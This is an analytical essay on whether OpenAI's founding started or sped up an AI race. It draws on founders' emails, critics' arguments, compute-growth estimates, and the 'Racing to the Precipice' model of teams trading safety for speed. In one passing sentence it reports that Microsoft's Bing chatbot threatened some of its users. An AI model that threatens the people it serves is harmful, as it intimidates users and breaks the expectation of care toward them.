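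Alexander has partly revised his view. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, written about a decade later, he says that he and other critics "didn't know about compute, training, or scaling yet". They had imagined AGI as a clever algorithm that could leak, after which anyone could run a leading laboratory. But the best models also need huge numbers of chips to train, so a person who downloads one can use or misuse it but can't easily improve on it. He is now neutral about whether companies should release their models for anyone to download, and estimates that the best freely available ones are about six months behind the best private ones.

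Sutskever was closer to the truth on this point, because he had made overwhelming hardware one of the conditions for disaster. But the importance of hardware undermines the founders' case for openness. If AGI depends on enormous computing power, publishing the science mostly helps other organisations that already have that power, such as Google and Facebook, and gives ordinary people much less of the "individual empowerment" that Altman wanted. To spread power as widely as he hoped, the founders would also have needed a way to share the computers, and none of their 2015 emails in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* discusses one.

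## Did the founding start a race?

DeepMind had been trying to build AGI for five years when OpenAI launched, so critics who blame OpenAI for a race have to explain what it changed. They have accused it of starting the race, speeding it up, and destroying the trust between people who worried about AGI. Any of these accusations could be true without the others.

Competition becomes a race only when it makes developers hurry or take less care. By February 2016, OpenAI's founders were hurrying to catch up with DeepMind. It is harder to tell whether Google ever hurried because of OpenAI.

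### What the critics say

Scott Alexander had attacked OpenAI's openness in 2015. In 2023 he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* that people working on AI safety in the early 2010s had wanted above all to avoid a race. They hoped that DeepMind, the first big AI company, would go slowly and get everything right. In his account, Musk "murdered that plan, mutilated the corpse, and danced on its grave" by founding OpenAI.

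Alexander also accused OpenAI of burning "timeline", meaning the years researchers had left to learn how to control AI. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date of superintelligence had moved from about 2043 to 2031 within roughly a year, which left researchers eight years instead of twenty. Alexander suspected that the forecasters had overreacted. Even if they hadn't, the new date doesn't show that OpenAI brought superintelligence 12 years closer, because the forecasters may have learned from ChatGPT that it was already closer than they had thought.

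The harshest critic is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In October 2021 he tweeted that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and ended a "nascent spirit of cooperation", and that everything else the people involved had done with their lives was a "rounding error" by comparison. LessWrong users debated the tweet in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*. In later remarks, collected by the quotation site Quotewise, Yudkowsky said the founders had worried about secret elites getting AI, when the real problem was that nobody knew how to build it.

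In a passage quoted in the *Book review* on LessWrong, Sebastian Mallaby writes that for people who had hoped that one project would build AGI, OpenAI's founding was "the moment when the serpent brought evil into the garden". Mallaby himself leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable, according to the reviewer. Hassabis also had a personal reason to stop trusting Musk, who had listened to DeepMind's plans at SpaceX four months before OpenAI's launch.

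A 2017 essay, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, explains how distrust could become dangerous even if nobody was greedy or reckless. With a comfortable lead, DeepMind could have stopped to check its work whenever it came close to something risky. But if the two laboratories were close competitors, each would trust itself more than the other, and if one began to hurry, the other might release a system that was only probably safe to forestall a worse one. The essay says it is more likely, however, that neither laboratory was yet working on anything relevant to superintelligence, in which case OpenAI's main harm was to draw money and attention away from safety research.

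### The competition before OpenAI

By the time OpenAI launched, large companies had been bidding against each other for AI researchers for three years, since the auction of Geoffrey Hinton's company. Facebook opened an AI laboratory under the researcher Yann LeCun in December 2013. Baidu hired Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, to lead its research in May 2014. According to the *Book review*, the investor Peter Thiel, who had backed DeepMind in 2010, stopped putting money in by late 2012 because it had become too expensive and too mainstream for him. Three years later, he was among the OpenAI backers named in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015).

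DeepMind also wanted to win. In an interview published as Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), Hassabis said that he and his colleagues had set out in 2010 to be "the first company to build artificial general intelligence". If they wanted to be first, they were already thinking about competitors, even if none was close.

In the same interview, Hassabis instead called the victory of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, the starting gun for the modern AI era, "including things like OpenAI", and said that OpenAI's founders had watched the match and "wanted a piece of that action". But the match took place in March 2016, three months after OpenAI launched, so it didn't give the founders the idea, though it may have made them work harder.

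So OpenAI did not begin the competition in AI. Its critics can reply that companies competing for researchers and better products weren't necessarily competing to build AGI. Hassabis refused to sell DeepMind to Zuckerberg because he thought Zuckerberg didn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. If Hassabis judged him correctly, Facebook wasn't racing towards AGI in 2014. In the LessWrong debate about Yudkowsky's tweet, one commenter argued that, because of OpenAI, the world had two leading AGI laboratories instead of one, and that two are much harder to coordinate. The commenter conceded that other laboratories would probably have appeared anyway.

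That version of the accusation is fairly persuasive, because OpenAI was the first well-funded laboratory whose founders meant it to rival DeepMind in building AGI. But OpenAI could not have started a race alone if DeepMind, the leader, carried on as before.

It is also unclear how much trust there was to destroy. In January 2015 LeCun, Hinton, Yudkowsky himself and DeepMind's three founders signed an open letter calling for research on making AI beneficial, but it didn't commit anyone to slow down or share their work. DeepMind's safety board first met that August. When Alexander claimed that everyone had been trying to avoid a race, a reader of Astral Codex Ten asked "Everyone being who?" and said it certainly wasn't the big technology companies, the chipmaker Nvidia or academics. The people who did want to avoid a race were few, but their goodwill still mattered because some of them ran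 the leading AGI laboratory.

Another participant in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* doubted that cooperation would have lasted even if OpenAI had never existed. A third thought AI would be harder to control by agreement than nuclear weapons or carbon emissions, partly because it cost so little to develop. That reason no longer holds for the best models, which cost so much to train that few organisations can afford to. This ought to make an agreement between those organisations easier.

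### "Slow Demis down"

In 2016 Google's policy staff contacted Brockman. According to Digitpatrox, he told Musk they were afraid that OpenAI would turn the public against companies that kept their AI code private. So Google had noticed OpenAI within months of its founding. But Google seems to have been worried about its own reputation, and nothing in Brockman's account suggests that it sped up its AI work.

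In January 2018 Musk told the other founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He wrote that everyone except Google would become irrelevant without immediate and dramatic action. The only remedies he could think of were major expansions of OpenAI and of Tesla's AI work. Andrej Karpathy, who had moved to Tesla, added that OpenAI might be making things worse by publishing, since Google could easily copy its advances and use them on a much larger scale. Field summarised these and later messages.

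In February, around the time Musk left the board, Shivon Zilis asked him to intervene against Hassabis. She wrote that there was "a very low probability of a good future if someone doesn't slow Demis down", and that Musk underestimated his influence over Hassabis. Musk doubted he could do much and suggested talking by phone that evening. Zilis didn't say how anyone might slow Hassabis down, and the published exhibits contain no sign that Musk tried. In July she passed on a rumour from Altman and another friend that some of DeepMind's inner circle met in a London coffee shop without their phones because they thought Hassabis was spying on them.

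That November Musk told Gabe Newell, co-founder of the games company Valve, that he hoped Tesla had at least an outside chance "to keep Google honest". In December Musk said that without a dramatic change, the probability of OpenAI being relevant to DeepMind was "0%. Not 1%." Altman answered that OpenAI had a good plan but was carrying it out too slowly.

These messages are good evidence that OpenAI was racing Google. Musk and Altman wanted to go faster because they thought Google was winning, and Zilis thought it would be irresponsible not to hold Google back. The messages don't provide any evidence that Google was racing OpenAI, and it had no reason to if Musk was right that OpenAI was irrelevant.

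### ChatGPT and Google's response

Google's researchers paid attention to OpenAI's language models. OpenAI released the first GPT in June 2018. Four months later, Google researchers introduced BERT, a language model in two sizes, and they made the smaller one the same size as GPT so they could compare it with OpenAI's model. This was ordinary scientific competition, and there is no sign that they took less care because of it.

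Google's behaviour changed much more after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but had opened it only to a limited number of testers. In December 2022 The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". On 6 February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. A few months after ChatGPT's release, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime", and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn".

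Hassabis told Fortune that Google merged its two AI groups in 2023 partly because even Google didn't have enough computing power for two leading projects. He said he was proud of building a "shipping culture" and of "shipping things fast", while remaining thoughtful and rigorous about what the company released. Google clearly sped up, in large part because of OpenAI. It is harder to say whether Google also became less careful, though Mallaby thinks the whole industry did. AI companies had seemed fairly cautious about releasing new models, but he writes that "the incentives for gradualism crumbled" once consumers took to ChatGPT.

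OpenAI's most consequential release, ChatGPT, was a product of racing. According to the *Book review*, OpenAI hurried it out because of a false rumour that Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, was about to release a similar product. Fear of Google therefore doesn't seem to have triggered the release.

OpenAI's founding made ChatGPT possible but didn't force anyone to hurry a release, so blaming all of this on the founding would be a stretch. ChatGPT came seven years later, after OpenAI had created a for-profit company and taken Microsoft's money, and OpenAI's managers could have decided differently at each of these points. Microsoft also made its own choices, such as launching a chatbot for its search engine Bing in February 2023, which soon threatened some of its users. One reader of Astral Codex Ten thought that Microsoft's public taunting of Google was the biggest escalation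 in recent history, arguably bigger than GPT-3.

The effects may have reached China. A commenter on Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* wrote that Zhu Song-Chun, a professor at Peking University, had just told a political conference that China should go all-in to beat the United States to AGI. The commenter blamed ChatGPT for making investment look compelling, and the AI safety community for creating the race. One speech is weak evidence, and Zhu may have thought the same before ChatGPT.

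Since then, each company has put pressure on the other. OpenAI declared its own code red after Google launched its Gemini 3 model in late 2025.

### Why the growth of computing can't settle it

If OpenAI had greatly sped up AI, the computing power used to train models might have grown faster after 2015. Epoch AI finds that it has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, doubling about every five and a half months, mainly because developers have spent more. Epoch AI's earlier *Training compute of frontier AI models* put the growth at 4.1-fold a year up to May 2024, with a likely range of 3.7 to 4.6. For the leading language models, Epoch AI estimates fivefold annual growth since 2020, with a range of four to six, and its *Trends in AI* still gave the figure of five in November 2026.

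These figures show that computing was already growing very fast in the five years before OpenAI launched, which counts against the idea that OpenAI transformed the pace of the whole field. The higher rate for language models is not good evidence of a later jump, because the ranges overlap and the estimates cover different sets of models.

But a steady trend doesn't show that OpenAI made no difference. Growth like this continues only if people spend much more money every year, and after 2018 OpenAI's results were among their reasons for doing so. Without OpenAI, the trend might have continued or flattened, and we can't tell which from a graph of what actually happened.

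The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. If developers had multiplied their computing by 4.6 each year instead of 3.7 for the seven years between OpenAI's launch and ChatGPT, they would have ended with 4.6 times as much as at the slower rate ((4.6 / 3.7)^7 ≈ 4.6), or roughly one extra year of normal growth. OpenAI could therefore have brought the field forward by a year without a visible change in the trend. Figures on computing also don't show how long companies tested their models or whether they trusted each other.

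### A model of an AI race

Two years before OpenAI launched, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a simple mathematical model to ask when competing teams would neglect safety.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. It also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

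A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' enmity. If *e* is 0, they don't care who wins, and if it is 1, they think a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, *µ*, determines how much skill matters compared with cutting safety. When *µ* is low, the teams are close in capability, and a small cut in safety can decide who wins.

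Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Then:

1. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, *d*, raises its chance of winning by *d*/*µ*.
2. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win.
3. It already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, so the cut adds *d*/*n* to its chance of causing a disaster.
4. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens when *s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n*). If this comes to more than 1, they take full precautions.

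Two teams that are bitter enemies, with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, each choose a safety level of 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Adding a third team lowers the safety level to 1/3 and raises the chance of disaster to 67%. If the enmity is halved, two teams take full precautions, and three teams each choose a level of 2/3. The table also shows the results when each team knows only its own capability and when every team knows everyone's.

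| Teams and enmity (*µ* = 1) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Three teams, *e* = 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Three teams, *e* = 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

More enmity between teams always makes a disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak will cut corners on safety to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close will do the same to stay ahead.

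An extra team can reduce the danger when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 3.1% with three. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

### How well the model fits OpenAI

The founding had some of the features that increase danger in the model. It added a team, and OpenAI later gave rise to others, including Anthropic and xAI. R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026) recounts that Musk started xAI in 2023. The founders' fear of Google also fits the model as a form of enmity. When Zilis wrote that a good future was very unlikely unless someone slowed Hassabis down, she was describing a value of *e* close to 1. In the model, people who believe this take more risks to win, whether or not they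 are right about their rival.

OpenAI's openness could have intensified a race or eased it. By publishing its results, OpenAI showed competitors how capable it was, which is usually worse in the model than if nobody knew. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that sharing research can also build trust and so reduce enmity. One participant in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* argued that a laboratory whose rivals always publish can spend time on safety because it will never be more than a few weeks or months behind. The model can't account for this argument because it assumes that a team loses everything even if it loses narrowly.

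The model also assumes that every team's capability is drawn from the same range, which fits 2015 badly because Google was far ahead of OpenAI, which had barely hired anyone. The version in which everyone knows everyone's capability handles this better. In that version, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. If *e* is 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, and one that is only 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1. A challenger therefore affects the leader more as it gets closer. This resembles what happened at Google, which did little about OpenAI for years and then hurried after ChatGPT. If the model is a fair guide, OpenAI's success made the world more dangerous by much more than its founding did.

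Coming first has also been less decisive than in the model, because competitors have so far caught up within months. Safety doesn't always slow developers down, either. In *AI arms race*, another LessWrong discussion, a commenter argued that developers need at least some safety for their systems to work in the real world. Carelessness can save a company time, but it can also hurt the company, as when Bing's threats embarrassed Microsoft.

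Most importantly, the model treats a developer without rivals as perfectly safe because it has no reason to skip any precaution. Few people who worry about AGI would believe that of DeepMind or anyone else. A lone developer might not know which precautions it needed, or might be impatient for profits. The model therefore exaggerates the harm done by a second team. It also doesn't include timing, so it can't help assess the accusation that OpenAI made AI arrive sooner.

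### AI without OpenAI

To judge that accusation, we have to guess who else would have scaled up language models and when. Several companies had some of what they needed to do it.

| Date | Developer | Step |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Google | Publishes the transformer |
| December 2017 | Baidu | Reports that neural networks improve predictably with more data |
| June 2018 | OpenAI | Releases the first GPT |
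| October 2018 | Google | Releases BERT |
| May 2020 | OpenAI | Describes GPT-3 |
| December 2021 | DeepMind | Describes Gopher, a larger language model than GPT-3 |
| September 2022 | Character.AI, founded by former Google researchers | Opens its chatbots to the public |
| November 2022 | OpenAI | Releases ChatGPT |

The case for a short delay is that the ingredients were all available outside OpenAI. Google had the transformer and far more chips, and Baidu had evidence that scale would pay off. If OpenAI hadn't existed, Sutskever would probably have stayed at Google, where he could have argued for large models at a company with much more computing power. Character.AI opened to the public two months before ChatGPT, so another company was already willing to release a chatbot. Alexander himself wrote that Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models a few months after GPT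 came out. A reader of Astral Codex Ten doubted that OpenAI had accelerated anything by more than 12 months, but gave no calculation.

But a rival can copy an idea in months even if it would have taken years to try it on its own. The case for a long delay without OpenAI rests on Google's reluctance to bet on scale. According to Mallaby, Hassabis and his colleagues called OpenAI's work "all brute force and no intelligence". Even with GPT-3 as an example, DeepMind took more than 18 months to publish a larger language model. Google also had search advertising to protect, since people who get answers from a chatbot may see fewer ads, and it had kept LaMDA from most of the public. Character.AI's founders did not leave Google until 2021, after GPT-3 had shown investors what language models could do. And without OpenAI, Anthropic, one of the companies that caught up so quickly, would not have existed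 in the same form.

Without OpenAI, a model like GPT-3 might have arrived one to three years later. DeepMind took 18 months with GPT-3 as an example and would probably have needed longer without it, but Google Brain or another company might have built such a model first. The delay to a chatbot as popular as ChatGPT is even harder to estimate, because OpenAI's own staff could not have been sure that so many people would want one, and a more cautious company might have waited years to release it.

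More recent judgements don't narrow the range much. Mallaby's history, published in 2026, leans towards seeing the race as inevitable, while the *Book review* questions this. They disagree partly about China. The book includes the argument that rivalry between the United States and China made it almost impossible to stop American companies from racing each other. The reviewer answered that hostile countries have reached agreements on nuclear weapons, and suspected that people cite China to justify a competition they want for less noble reasons. Musk, Brockman and Sutskever had been competing with Google for a year and a half when Musk told the other two, in July 2017, that China would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". He thought this might be another reason to change course, and Brockman's plan ended with a government project.

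Even if a race was inevitable, starting it three years later would have given safety researchers more time, though they disagree about how useful that time would have been. One told Alexander that there had been almost nothing worth experimenting on five years earlier, so faster progress had made sense then. Another, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, replied that researchers still didn't understand how AlexNet, the image-recognition system Sutskever had helped build in 2012, worked internally.

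### Was a counterweight worth the competition?

OpenAI's defenders can accept that it made AI arrive sooner and still think it did more good than harm. The founders' own reason for starting it was that competition would prevent one company from controlling AGI, and so far no company controls it.

*My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) says OpenAI has on balance reduced the risk of catastrophe, mainly because it released products that were helpful but visibly fallible, so people could discuss AI's dangers using a real example. This describes well what happened after ChatGPT, although Google might have had the same effect with a similar product a few years later.

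A participant in the debate over Yudkowsky's tweet offered a less obvious defence, that the world got an earlier warning because OpenAI had much less money than DeepMind. If DeepMind had been the first to discover that scaling up a language model leads to AGI, it could have scaled up very quickly, leaving the world less time between seeing what AGI would look like and having it. Alexander described a related argument that if researchers find the best methods early, further progress depends on building enormous computers, which takes time and is hard to hide.

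Alexander was sceptical of such plans because they need so much to go right later. Hurrying now to gain time later makes sense only if the leader keeps its lead and uses it to work on safety instead of products. OpenAI did promise in its charter that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would stop competing and help that project. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In the model, this would turn two teams into one just when the danger was greatest. But Alexander asked who would decide whether a rival qualified, and the founders' opinion of Hassabis makes it hard to imagine them choosing DeepMind.

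Having several developers also makes it harder for any of them to refuse a customer. Axios reported that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for insisting on limits to military uses of its AI, such as mass surveillance and running weapons without human control. Rivals then accepted the "all lawful use" terms that Anthropic had rejected, and Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for any lawful government purpose. Anthropic's refusal would have constrained the Pentagon far more if Anthropic had been the only developer, though the Pentagon would have got what it wanted without any refusal if the only developer had been Google.
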